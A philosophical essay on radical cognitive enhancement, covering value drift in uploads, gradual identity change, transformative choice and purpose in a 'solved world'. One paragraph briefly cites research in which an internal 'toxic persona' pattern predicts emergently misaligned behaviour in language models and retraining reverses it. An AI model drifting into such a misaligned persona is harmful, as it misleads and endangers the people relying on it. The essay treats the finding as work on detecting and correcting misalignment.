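Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers groups of uploads copied from the same person and working closely together. Their managers could save a version they trusted and regularly replace the working copies with fresh copies of it. This would limit changes in the copies' loyalties even if nobody could detect them, because no copy would last long enough for its experiences to change it much.

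This prevents gradual drift better than watching for it does, but it can't remove a fault that was already in the saved version, so every fresh copy would have it. It also stops the copies from learning anything that lasts. If Joan went back to the same state every evening, she would never become superintelligent. Keeping her new knowledge while resetting her values would require separating the two, but much of what she knows about her brother is bound up with caring about him.

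Resetting suits the reviewer better, because a fresh copy of the original Joan could judge each upgrade without drifting between reviews. But each copy would disappear after her review, along with whatever she had learned or felt during it. Shulman expects pressure towards groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group, and a copy might accept her own end if she thought of the other copies as her continued life. Joan may not think of them that way, and a reviewer who fears the end of the session is poorly placed to judge.

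The superintelligence could do some of the checking without making copies, by looking inside the upload. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes something similar in language models. A pattern of internal activity associated with a toxic character predicted the bad behaviour, and training on a few hundred good examples could reverse the change. A superintelligence that understood Joan's brain well enough might see her sympathy weakening before she snubbed anyone. But it would have to judge whether she was losing her sympathy or learning to direct it better, and it could not tell from her circuits alone.

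## Whether growing slowly protects identity and meaning

Most writers who favour radical enhancement want it to be gradual. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) describes a staged programme in which uploading or the gradual replacement of the nervous system comes late. One of Bostrom's conditions for surviving the change is that it happen slowly, and Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) recommends small changes to a mind over big ones.

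There are at least three reasons to want slow growth. It might keep Joan the same person. It might give people time to notice mistakes and undo them. Or growing might be one of the good things in a life, and Joan would miss it if she became superintelligent overnight. A pace that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others.

### Replacing a brain a little at a time

The main argument that going slowly protects identity is a thought experiment in Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014), in which circuits replace 1% of a man's brain each month. If the man, Dave, survives each replacement, the finished upload must still be Dave.

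Anyone who rejects this has to say that one of the replacements ended the person's existence. Chalmers would then repeat the argument with smaller parts, down to a single neuron. If replacing one neuron could do that, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing us without our knowing.

Critics can answer that the argument resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough grains does. Perhaps Dave survives to a large degree as next month's system and to a smaller degree as each later one. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, because our brains also replace their matter over the years, and on this view that might be slowly killing us too.

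He accepts a process that takes years, and sees no difference in principle if it takes hours or minutes. In his strongest case, Dave stays awake throughout, so a single stream of consciousness runs from the first replacement to the last. This requires the replaced parts to be small, but the process can still be quick. He is less sure about replacing the whole brain at once, and philosophers disagree about the similar case of teletransportation into new matter. In a 2009 survey he cites, 38% leaned towards thinking the person would survive and 31% towards thinking she would die.

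So the argument supports a gradual upload, which could take only a few hours. It also depends on each circuit behaving exactly like the part it replaces. Dave ends up with the thoughts and desires he would have had anyway, whereas Joan is enhanced so that she will think differently. Chalmers discusses enhancement separately and briefly. He finds it reasonable to hold that a person survives a complete overhaul if it goes one component at a time, with "reasonable psychological continuity" between successive stages.

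### Losing 5% at a time

Suppose each step of Joan's enhancement preserves 95% of the direct links that still join her to the woman she was at the start. After 14 steps she has about 49% of the original links (0.95¹⁴), and after 50 steps about 8%. But the links between each stage and the one before it stay far above the half that Parfit required for a strong connection, so psychological continuity never breaks.

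Smaller steps don't change the result if the total change is the same. If the engineers divide each step into ten, each small step preserves about 99.5% of the links, but after 500 of them Joan still ends with about 8%. Someone who thinks survival requires only continuity should be satisfied, but Joan has lost nearly as much connectedness as if the whole change had happened overnight.

The 8% may matter more or less than it sounds. If Joan loses her memories of hotel breakfasts and keeps her love for her brother, she may have kept most of what she cares about. Engineers could try to protect the most important links, but any protection would come from choosing well rather than from going slowly.

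Small steps do let her stop partway. Suppose her life improves by the same amount at each of the 50 steps, until it is ten times as good as it is now. As before, we can multiply how good each stage is by how closely she is connected to it. Staying as she is scores 1. The final stage scores only 10 × 0.077 = 0.77, but step 14 scores about 1.7, because her life is then three and a half times as good and she still has almost half her links. After that, each step improves her life by about 5% or less and removes 5% of her remaining links, so she gains nothing by continuing.

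These figures are invented, and if every step made her life 10% better than the last, she would have a reason to keep going. But they suggest that people who care about connectedness might want moderate enhancement rather than none, which is close to Agar's position.

### Time to notice a mistake

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce describes an experiment that shows why engineers might want to change one thing at a time. In 1999, Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person with the same enhancement adding a variant of a second gene to dull the pain, and notes that the number of things to consider grows quickly. If Joan made both changes in the same week as four others, it would be hard to tell which one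 had made her knee hurt.

Some faults take a long time to appear. Pearce points out that proper trials of such changes in long-lived people would take decades. If a fault takes ten years to show and Joan has an upgrade every year, she will have had about nine more before anyone notices it, and undoing the faulty one may mean undoing those too. If she waits ten years after each upgrade, 50 upgrades will take 500 years. She may have that long, since the superintelligence has cured ageing. It might also be able to predict many faults without the wait.

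Waiting is useful only if someone checks and the step can be reversed. If it can't, Joan has more time to worry about the change but cannot undo it. As with her values, the shift at each step may also be too small for anyone to notice, however long they look.

### The right speed for a good life

Some writers think growing more intelligent would be worth experiencing for its own sake. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) suggests that a good life would have a "eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", meaning the speed of growth that makes a life go best.

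Yudkowsky starts from the idea that people enjoy problems that are hard for them but not hopeless. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can learn a lot by solving one, such as how to swap a few pieces while leaving the rest alone, and why some arrangements are impossible. A second cube teaches much less. Learning therefore uses up some of the problems a mind can enjoy, but it also brings others within reach. He thinks that becoming more intelligent does the same on a larger scale, and that the supply of good problems grows faster than the mind does.

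A person could grow too slowly. As she gathers experiences, she needs more powerful concepts to connect them, or they become a mass of unconnected memories. She could also grow too fast. *31 Laws of Fun* says people shouldn't become smarter faster than they can integrate their new intelligence. Even at the right speed, Joan would leave each level having explored only a tiny fraction of it. Yudkowsky regards this as a real loss, and thinks an improved existence would need no more tragedy than this.

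Neither limit is firm. People already cope with decades of experience by forgetting most of it, so the danger of growing too slowly applies mainly to someone who wants to remember everything. A superintelligence might also be able to fit new abilities into Joan's mind so well that she could use them at once. The better reason to go slowly is that if she jumped straight from surveying to superintelligence, thousands of problems that would have delighted her along the way would become trivial before she had tried them.

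### Growth over generations

Pearce describes a much slower process, in which parents choose genes for their children. He expects the gains in intelligence and happiness to build up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. At 30 years per generation, a thousand years would be about 33 generations, each only a little cleverer than the one before.

This has some attractions. Each child would grow up among others with similar abilities, and nobody would have to watch their old interests fade. Mistakes would still harm the children born with them, but people would have time to learn from one generation before making many changes to the next. Nobody would turn into anyone else, so the problem of identity would not arise.

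It would do little for Joan for the same reason, since she would have brilliant descendants but would not become superintelligent herself. Pearce compares the process to humanity growing up, with today's kind of human disappearing as small children do. But Joan would not become her descendants the way a child becomes an adult.

This timetable is his forecast for inherited genes, not a recommendation. He doubts that generations will continue as they do now once people stop ageing. He also expects adults to edit their own genes, with changes that are almost unnoticeable at first and then explosive. Anyone who wants growth to take many generations would have to find another way to make people wait.

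### Twenty years in a week

For an upload, "slow" can mean slow in her own experience or slow by the calendar. If Joan runs 1,000 times faster than a brain, she experiences 20 years in about a week. She might spend those years exploring what a single upgrade lets her do, and feel that she was growing at a sensible pace. But her brother would say goodbye to her one Sunday and meet someone 19 years older the next. At that speed, even Pearce's thousand years would pass in one calendar year.

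The eudaimonic rate should depend on the time she experiences, because she has to integrate what she learns. Her links to her earlier self would also fade with what she experiences and what the engineers change, no matter how few calendar days pass.

Checks by other people depend on calendar time. Joan lives through more than five months while a doctor spends four hours examining her. Running fast also helps, because a fault that takes ten years of experience to appear will show up in under four days. But some faults would appear only in response to outside events, and nobody can find out in four days how she will treat her brother during a long illness.

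She could run at ordinary speed while people check each upgrade, and faster afterwards. An enhancement would then be slow by both clocks when it mattered. The difficulty is that other uploads might not wait. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, reports the view that minds made of software could copy and edit themselves vastly faster than biological ones, with proposed timetables for runaway improvement ranging from months down to minutes. (He doubts that digital computers could have conscious minds at all.)

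### When people choose different speeds

Even small differences in speed add up. Suppose ability can be measured on a single scale, and Joan's grows by 2% a year while her neighbour's grows by 10%. After 50 years, Joan has 2.7 times her starting ability and her neighbour has 117 times hers. The neighbour may not be reckless, since that may be the speed at which she flourishes. Zubon had this kind of person in mind when commenting on *Amputation of Destiny*.

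Those who fall behind then have a reason to hurry. Joan might prefer a world in which everyone grew at 2%, but if her neighbours are growing at 10%, she may speed up so that she can still talk to them and have some say in what they decide. If everyone reasons this way, they will all grow faster than most of them think is good. The superintelligence can reduce this pressure by ensuring that everyone who falls behind has food, safety and medical care, but it can't make much greater minds enjoy talking to Joan.

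A shared limit would solve the problem if people kept to it. Pearce expects governments to try to regulate how people edit their own genomes, but he considers it an open question whether they will succeed, and he expects skilled users to resent any restriction. Uploads would be harder to police. If an upload running 1,000 times faster than a brain broke the limit on Friday evening, she would have had almost seven years to improve herself by Monday morning, so the enforcer would have to notice before then. Like Yudkowsky's governing system, the enforcer would also have to be stronger than anyone it restrained. People who grew slowly to avoid living under a greater mind would therefore still live under one.

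### A limit people set for themselves

One could reply that people could agree to the limit and appoint an enforcer for that one rule. The enforcer would be less like a guardian than a referee, who may be the most powerful person on the pitch but doesn't play. Yudkowsky describes a similar idea in *31 Laws of Fun*, where the world has stable rules that are the same for everyone.

At first, the rule might need to bind only the superintelligence, which would carry out the upgrades and could refuse to give anyone the next one too soon. Nobody would have to be punished, and patients would not depend on the person upgrading fastest to find a cure, because the superintelligence would already be working on it. But this would work only until people could upgrade themselves.

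Agreement would also be hard to reach. Pearce quotes Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should be guided by what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", and objects that people might all accept such a formula while meaning different things by it. Joan and her neighbour could agree that nobody should grow faster than is good for everyone, but disagree about whether that means 2% or 10%. Zubon thought it odd for one person to restrict another's intelligence because she herself wasn't ready for anyone so clever, and someone who had never agreed to the limit could fairly make that complaint.

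People who agreed to the limit would change as they grew. Joan might sign at 52 and, two centuries later, see the agreement as a promise made by a much less intelligent woman. If she could leave whenever she liked, the limit would fail as soon as she wanted to break it. If she couldn't, her consent would give the enforcer the right to stop her, but the enforcer would still have to be stronger than she was. People who mainly want to live their own lives may accept that, but those who want no greater mind above them won't.

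Growing slowly protects the experience of growing better than it protects against mistakes or preserves identity, as long as Joan has enough subjective time. It helps with mistakes if each step is reversible and other people have enough calendar time to check it. It can also preserve identity by keeping each stage of her growth connected to the next, but she can stay closely connected to the woman she was at the start only if the total change is limited.

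## Whether anyone can rationally choose to become superintelligent

Before Joan agrees to even a small first step, she has to decide whether she wants to become superintelligent. People often make big decisions by imagining each possible future and picking the one they prefer. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this method fails for some of life's most important choices, and her argument seems to fit Joan's choice even better than Paul's own examples.

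### An offer to become a vampire

Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, describes a one-time chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would bring immortality, great strength and new senses, along with a need to drink blood and avoid sunlight. All your friends have already accepted. They tell you that life now has a purpose it never had before, but that a mere human can't understand what being a vampire is like.

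Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. An epistemically transformative experience teaches people something they can't learn any other way. Her example is trying durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. If you have eaten pineapple but never durian, you can't choose between them by asking which taste you prefer. A personally transformative experience changes what someone cares about. Trying durian rarely does that. Becoming a vampire would transform someone in both ways, and Paul thinks having a first child usually does too.

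Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. If Joan can't imagine an outcome, she has no value to put into the sum. If the outcome changes what she values, she has two values, one before the change and one after, and the theory has no rule for which to use.

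Both problems are extreme when the choice is whether to become superintelligent. Someone considering parenthood can look after a niece for a weekend and talk to parents whose minds work much like hers. By Chalmers's standard, Joan is more like a mouse wondering whether to become human. New parents also keep many of their old concerns, whereas a superintelligence might keep few of Joan's.

In *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) apply Paul's argument to enhancement. They argue that a choice is rational by a person's own values only if she has enough relevant information, and that for some enhancements she can't get it beforehand. They compare this to a game show in which a contestant who wants the bigger cash prize has to pick a fluffy orange box or a shiny purple one. She has no reason to pick either until the host tells her that purple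 boxes always hold more money.

The example also shows that the contestant doesn't need to see inside the boxes if the host can tell her which is better. The superintelligence could likewise tell Joan which future is better. But the contestant will still want money after she opens the box, whereas Joan's wants will change, so somebody first has to decide whose standards the superintelligence should use.

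### Choosing in order to find out

Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. Joan can know how much she values discovery without knowing what she would discover.

Pettigrew (2018) objects in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that this doesn't change the decision. Discovering the taste of durian and eating durian are the same act, with the same result. If enjoyment matters as well as novelty, Paul is telling people to ignore enjoyment because they can't predict it. Ignoring it may be fine when choosing breakfast, where the worst result is an unpleasant taste, but Joan could be risking centuries of misery.

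Curiosity also gives her less reason to become superintelligent than it might seem. She would also discover who she becomes by living for 300 years as a human. If she only wants to know what it is like to have a greater mind, she might find out within hours, but she would have to remain superintelligent afterwards.

### Treating the unknown as a risk

Pettigrew prefers to treat an unknown value like any other uncertainty. Suppose a man doesn't know whether being a parent would be worth −12, 3 or 10 to him. He learns that 30% of parents give the first answer, 60% the second and 10% the third. The expected value of parenthood for him is then −3.6 + 1.8 + 1 = −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0, he should stay childless, even though he can't imagine what being a parent would be like.

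Paul thinks that someone who decided in this way would be alienated from his own choice, because he would be following data about other people instead of his own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the man uses the data because they are evidence about himself. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects instead that rational decisions have to rest on knowledge, and that general statistics may not give a person knowledge about his own case. For example, about 0.7% of living people will die in the next year, but a stranger who applied that figure to Pettigrew would ignore his age and sex, which might make his own risk very different.

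Joan can't use statistics if nobody has yet become superintelligent. The superintelligence could study her brain and make a prediction about her in particular, which would meet Moss's objection better than a survey of other people. Joan couldn't check the prediction, but patients rely on surgeons in much the same way, and most still feel that the decision to have an operation was their own.

So the first of Paul's problems seems manageable if Joan has good reason to trust her adviser. The second is harder, because even if she could predict perfectly what the enhanced mind will value, she still wouldn't know how much weight to give its values now.

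### How much each self should count

Pettigrew compares a person to an organisation whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions on behalf of them all. She should score each option by taking a weighted average of the values her selves would give it if she chose it.

Suppose that staying human is worth 10 to Joan now and 10 to the later Joan who stays. Becoming superintelligent is worth 4 to Joan now and 20 to the enhanced mind. If she gives her present self a weight of *w* and her later self the rest, staying scores 10, while becoming superintelligent scores:

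**4*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 − 16*w***

This is more than 10 only if *w* is below 0.625. Becoming superintelligent scores 12 with equal weights, but only 8 if she gives her present self three-quarters of the weight.

Equal weights have strange results. If each year of life counts as one self and Joan expects to live another thousand years, her present self gets about a thousandth of the total weight. Pettigrew also points out that equal weights can favour changing one's values over improving the world. People living under an oppressive government might score higher by learning to love it than by working for modest reforms. A superintelligence would make such changes very easy, since it could alter Joan until she valued sitting in a chair at 1,000.

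Pettigrew therefore thinks it is often reasonable to give more weight to the present self, and to later selves with similar values. For example, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his future pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. If the older Fernando wants this more intensely, his values are also further from the younger Fernando's, so his wishes get less weight. Similarly, a very high score from the enhanced mind need not determine Joan's choice.

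Pettigrew gives no formula for the exact weights. Two people could agree on every other number in the example and still choose differently, because one of them gives more weight to her current values. That seems acceptable for a choice about one's own life, although the calculation then clarifies their disagreement without resolving it.

### Whether the scores can be compared

The calculation also assumes that Joan's 10 and the enhanced mind's 20 are on the same scale. We can measure how strongly someone wants a thing by asking what gamble between her best and worst outcomes she would accept instead. This shows how her wants compare with each other, but the numbers at the two ends of the scale are arbitrary. Averaging two minds' scores might therefore be like averaging a temperature in Celsius with one in Fahrenheit.

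One way to compare what different minds value is to score each mind's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1. Pettigrew rejects this because of people like Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse horrors. Each new horror becomes his 0 and raises his scores for other outcomes, so he would seem to value lemon ice cream more just because he had thought of a new form of torture. The method would work even worse for a superintelligence, which might imagine outcomes so much better and worse than ours that everything in a human life scored between 0.499 and 0.501.

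Pettigrew suggests asking the later self to compare differences. For example, the enhanced Joan might judge that the value she places on surveying has fallen by as much as the gap between the values she once placed on surveying and filing. Two suitable comparisons like this put both selves' values on one scale. But only a mind that remembers the old values well can make them, and Joan has to choose before that mind exists. If the enhanced Joan's 20 is worth 8 on the present Joan's scale, she should stay human whatever the weights, because any weighted average of 4 and 8 is less than 10.

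### Growing into a value

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard rejects the idea that people change their values in a single leap, and describes people who work towards values they only partly grasp. A woman might take a classical music class because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear. Callard calls her reasons proleptic. They appeal to something she already cares about, but they also point towards a value she hopes to appreciate later and knows she has only a defective understanding of now. Thomason explains in a review, also called *Aspiration*, that people thinking of becoming parents spend time with children and try to picture family life, so the moment they decide is only one part of a longer process.

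Joan could approach a slightly greater mind in this way. She might accept an enhancement that helped her follow four musical lines at once, spend a year listening to quartets, and then decide whether she wanted to hear more. She could make each choice without knowing what it is like to be a superintelligence.

But Callard's aspirants change through their own efforts, and enhancement may leave them little to do. Philosophical Disquisitions describes Agar's example of an implant that replaces the parts of the brain responsible for developing mathematical ability. Someone who received one overnight would not have come to love mathematics by doing it. Callard's account therefore gives more support to enhancements that help Joan learn than to those that give her the finished ability.

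Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the problem of life-changing decisions before Paul, in *Big Decisions* (2006). She argues that decision theory fits only ordinary, middle-sized decisions, just as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In her terms, a person opts when she makes a life-changing decision knowingly, aware that she is giving up another life and probably can't go back. A person converts when a new conviction seizes her, and she may hardly feel that she has a choice. A person drifts when she makes a series of ordinary decisions and only later sees where they have led.

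Joan could easily drift into superintelligence. She might want a better memory this year and quicker reading the next, with a good reason each time, and never ask whether she wants to become superintelligent. Gradual growth spares her a leap into the unknown, but it can also leave her without an occasion to decide. If she wants to opt, she will have to stop now and then to consider the whole course, not just the next improvement.

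Ruth Chang suggests in *Transformative Choices* that a choice can also change someone directly, apart from any experience that follows it. Joan might make a human life matter more to her by committing herself to it, and she could do the same with growth. This may help if she finds neither future clearly better, but a commitment won't make a miserable life worth having.

### The pod people are glad

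By the time Joan chooses, other people may already have become superintelligent, and she could ask them whether it was worth it. Bostrom relies on the judgment of people who already have more of a capacity, and Mill would trust those who have known both kinds of life. Paul's vampires have lived as both humans and vampires, but Paul thinks it would be unwise to rely on their word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

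Agar (2018) makes a similar point in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. In the story, the aliens' victims wake up as pod people, who no longer feel love or ambition and mainly want to convert everyone else. They are glad to have changed. Agar doesn't claim that their lives are objectively bad, but he thinks it would be a mistake for a human to join them. He argues that it is appropriate to prioritize one's attitudes before such a change over those one expects to have after it.

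The pod people's gladness is no evidence in favour of becoming one, because the process would make them glad whether or not their new lives were good. The same may be true of enhanced people. Joan would need some reason to think that they approve of their lives because of something in those lives, and not just because of what the engineers did to their brains. Bostrom's musicians provide better evidence in this respect, since nobody altered them to make them like music.

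Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, agrees with much of this but doesn't think it matters whether the threatened values are distinctively human. A young radical might have good reason to avoid becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though being one isn't inhuman. And a person who had always hated having emotions might lose little by becoming a pod person. So Joan's choice should depend on what she cares about most, not on what is typical of her species.

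A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that Agar's reasoning could justify resisting almost any deep change. Romans who feared Christianity and Americans who defended racial segregation also thought their fundamental values were under threat. Agar could reply that he is discussing what is prudent for one person, not what is just. But people can also be wrong about what is good for them, so Joan's present attitudes should carry a good deal of weight without settling the question.

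Pettigrew finds another mistake in the thought "I'll be glad I did it". He imagines a restaurant with two set menus, each beginning with a pill. The first pill makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second makes you hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. Only the second menu leaves you glad you didn't get the other dessert. But the first menu is obviously better, because you eat something you love.

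An enhanced Joan might likewise shudder at the thought of being human again, but her reaction is weak evidence of how good a human life is for the human who lives it. We should compare how good the enhanced life is for her with how good a human life would be for the Joan who stayed human. Pettigrew also discusses judging nudges by whether people approve of them afterwards, and notes that this test can give the wrong answer when the nudge itself changed their values. If the superintelligence coaxed Joan into enhancement, it couldn't justify this by pointing out that she was pleased afterwards.

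She could still learn a lot from enhanced people by asking whether they are ever in pain, how often they see their families, and how many have asked to change back. These are questions of fact, and she can use her own values to decide what the answers mean for her. She should be more careful with their overall verdict.

### A judge who knows everything

Some philosophers define a person's good as, roughly, whatever she would choose if she fully understood all the lives open to her. Bostrom uses a similar theory by David Lewis. On this view, a greatly enhanced Joan might be the best possible judge of what is good for the present Joan.

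Norlin (1995) describes the philosopher Connie Rosati's attack on this idea of a person's fully informed self as her "Ideal Advisor". Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. The adviser might have to become a very different sort of person to learn so much, and then it isn't clear why its opinion should have authority over Joan. Rosati also objects that such theories tie a person to her current motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. The theory could then count Joan's wish to be less envious, but it wouldn't guarantee that the adviser still shared the wish.

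The philosopher David Sobel doubts that anyone could know every life from the inside. Some people have never learned that there are other ways to live, and an adviser who has already tried a hundred lives can't experience that ignorance. If the adviser forgets each life before beginning the next, it must remember them all together at the end to compare them. It would then judge each life from a point of view that the person living it never had.

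Sobel also suggests that a fully informed self might see the ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary self would be better off dead. Defenders of the theory can answer that the adviser should say what it would want if it were about to become Joan as she is now, with her abilities and limits. This is a better question to ask a superintelligence, which might advise her to stay human.

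### A month as a superintelligence

You can learn what durian tastes like by taking one bite. Joan might similarly ask the superintelligence to enhance her for a month and then change her back, so that she could decide from experience. But by the end of the month she might see no reason to return, just as she might see no reason to restore a saved version of herself. The change would then be what Agar calls rationally irreversible, even if the technology could reverse it.

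Even if she did return, her human brain might not be able to retain what she had learned. She might remember being delighted but not what had delighted her. Her own report would still be useful, and she would probably trust it more than a stranger's, but it would be closer to testimony than to first-hand knowledge of the experience.

The trial might also spoil the life Joan came back to. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel but knows that writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't bothered. After a month as a greater mind, Joan might likewise find chess and her friends' conversation dull, and choose enhancement to escape a boredom that the trial had caused. The superintelligence could erase her memory of the month, but then she would have learned nothing from it. A trial of a slightly better memory would be safer and easier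 to remember afterwards, though she would learn only about the next step.

She could instead enhance a copy of herself and ask for its opinion, and she might also want the copy to check whether her values would survive. The copy would remember her brother and her fear of dependence, so it could answer in terms that mattered to her. If it remembered her old desires well enough, it could also compare the two scales, which she can't do herself. Its approval would raise the same doubts as the pod people's, but she should probably take advice not to follow more seriously, because a process that tends to make people approve would not explain that advice.

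### Staying human is also a leap

If Joan can't find a rational way to choose enhancement, she faces a similar problem in choosing to stay as she is. Nobody has ever lived for 300 years in the care of a mind that can meet almost every need, so she can't know what that would be like, and it will probably change what she cares about. Paul discusses a man, deaf from birth, who is deciding whether to have a cochlear implant. He can't know what hearing would be like for him, but unlike Joan, he knows the life he would keep if he declined.

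Pettigrew cites research finding that training as a police officer leads people to value conformity more. Centuries of care might similarly lead Joan to value comfort, or to lose interest in proofs she can't follow. If she ended up content, that wouldn't show she had chosen well, for the same reason the pod people's gladness doesn't.

This also changes the calculation, in which staying was worth 10 to both the present and the later Joan. If Joan would value her life at 16 after a century under care, becoming superintelligent is the better choice only if the present Joan's weight is below 0.4. If she would value it at 6, becoming superintelligent is the better choice whenever that weight is below 0.7. Joan therefore has to predict how two different future selves would value their lives.

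Davies draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen for a reason to stay that doesn't depend on these predictions. Cohen thought we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something better. For example, we don't drop an old friend when we meet someone funnier. Joan can apply this to her friendship with her brother without knowing anything about posthuman joys. But it is a reason to protect what she has now, and some of that, such as the work she is proud of, may also disappear under the superintelligence's care.

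Joan could put off the decision, and her first years in a superintelligence's care would probably be much easier to imagine than her first years as one. But if she decides a century from now, that care will have shaped her by then. If she wants her present self to have a say, she could write down now what would count as a good reason to become superintelligent, and ask the superintelligence to show it to her from time to time. Otherwise, she may stay human without ever having chosen to.

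## Whether purpose survives when enhancement is effortless

Suppose Joan decides to expand her abilities, partly because she looks forward to the learning. She plans to spend a winter on group theory and ten years learning to write string quartets. Then the superintelligence tells her it can put both abilities into her brain overnight. She would wake up with all the skill she had hoped for, so the ten years of practice would have no point.

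In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where humanity has built superintelligence safely and uses it well. As a result, no practical purpose requires human effort, and people can also reshape human nature.

### Two kinds of redundancy

Bostrom separates shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, from deep redundancy. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, finds Bostrom persuasive that people could cope with shallow redundancy by building a culture of leisure around hobbies, nature, food, art and conversation.

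In deep redundancy, machines can also do what people would have done with their leisure. People don't need to exercise to get fit, because tiny robots can condition their bodies while they sleep. They don't need to study either, because an AI can edit new knowledge into their brains. Bostrom even applies this to raising children. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* explains that if an AI nanny does it better, parents who insist on doing it themselves cause some harm.

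A solved world is also plastic, meaning that people can change their surroundings almost at will. If they can do the same to their own minds and bodies, they have what Bostrom calls autopotency. A person with this power who felt useless could remove the feeling.

In *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. People have always had to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and he wonders what would give their lives shape if they didn't.

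### Why a greater mind doesn't bring purpose back

In the same interview, Bostrom describes a purpose as something worthwhile that a person has to work towards over time, using her various abilities. If she can get the same result by asking, she no longer has to work towards it.

Becoming superintelligent doesn't remove these shortcuts. Joan could take on much harder problems, but the machine could solve those too. Bostrom thinks anyone hoping to match the machines at a task would probably have to start changing early and go nearly as fast as possible, which would mean giving up slow growth. Even if Joan caught up, she would only be as good as a machine that was already available.

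Personal growth used to be something others couldn't do for us. Joan could hire someone to build her a wall, but she had to learn Italian herself. Once an AI can install Italian in her mind, studying is just a slower way to get it, and an overnight enhancement is no more her achievement than a new knee would be. Nozick raised the same worry with his transformation machine, which would make us into whoever we want to be.

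This weakens only some of the arguments for growth. If Joan wakes up able to hear more in a Beethoven quartet, she really does hear more, and Bostrom's earlier case for posthuman capacities rests mainly on goods like that. Perfectionists who value *having* great capacities can be satisfied too. Those who value *developing* them have a problem, and so does Yudkowsky, who thinks growing at the right speed is part of a good life. Joan could still grow at that speed, but she would have to turn down a faster method every morning.

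### Whether the world would really be solved

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that utopia would leave people with nothing to strive for. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* discusses two things that technology can't give everyone, first place in a contest and control over other people, but Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that Bostrom underrates them. Once one kind of AI can copy itself and its descendants multiply faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially, and they will eventually compete for space and energy even with minds that have no interest in reproducing. A superintelligence that wanted to turn a mountain into candy might then have to compete with ten thousand others that had different plans for it.

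The arithmetic supports Schwitzgebel if nobody limits reproduction. Even if civilisation expands at almost the speed of light, the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time, and a population growing at any steady exponential rate will eventually outgrow it. A superintelligence strong enough to protect Joan might impose a limit, though Schwitzgebel thinks a world without such competition would be unstable.

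But scarcity doesn't guarantee that anyone needs Joan's effort. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht. If one owns a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first will want a longer one, but he won't get it sooner by doing the welding himself. Joan could likewise want the mountain badly and still do best by letting her servant negotiate for it. Competition would give her a reason to make an effort herself only if she could compete better than the servant could on her behalf.

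### Purposes with no shortcut

Bostrom's simplest remedy is for people to set goals that include limits on how they may reach them, as the players of Suits's games do. Joan could apply this to learning by making it her goal to write a quartet with skills she had acquired through practice.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts in his *Book Review* that even sport would survive. He imagines scientists who understand genes and training so well that a computer can tell each weightlifter exactly how much she will be able to lift in two years. The gold medal would then go to whichever of the few most gifted athletes never missed a session. If people had robot bodies, the medal would go to whoever had the best one.

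This may well ruin weightlifting as a spectacle, but it matters less to the lifters. Most amateur marathon runners know they won't win and can guess their finishing time fairly closely, and they still run. A superintelligent Joan might be worse off than these runners, because she could work out the result herself in more detail than she wanted.

Other people can also give her a purpose. In Bostrom's example, A wants B to get what B wants, and B wants A to do something personally, so A has to do it. Alexander imagines someone who promises to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a reason to climb it. He finds this a little gimmicky, and the friend could reasonably reply that it would be easier for the other person to stop being sad.

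The idea works better when the wish wasn't invented to keep someone else busy. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, gives the example of a bride who asks Joan to speak at her wedding. She will be disappointed if an AI writes the speech, however good it is, because she wanted Joan to think about her. Bostrom expects many of the purposes that remain to come from relationships and communities like this. But he also expects some AI companions to become very compelling, and he can't tell whether our dislike of that is wisdom or just a result of when we grew up.

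Traditions work in a similar way. If robots performed a village's rituals, the village wouldn't have kept its tradition. Alexander gives the examples of fasting on Yom Kippur and of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. He worries that religions would lose their mystery if greater minds found out which one was true, but that wouldn't affect the grandmother's wish.

Bostrom suspects that there are many such reasons for acting, which he calls quiet values. They include honouring ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He says we barely notice them now because pain and injustice take up our attention, much as daylight hides the stars. If he is right, a greater mind might notice quiet values that Joan would miss, which is a reason to grow even if growing takes no effort.

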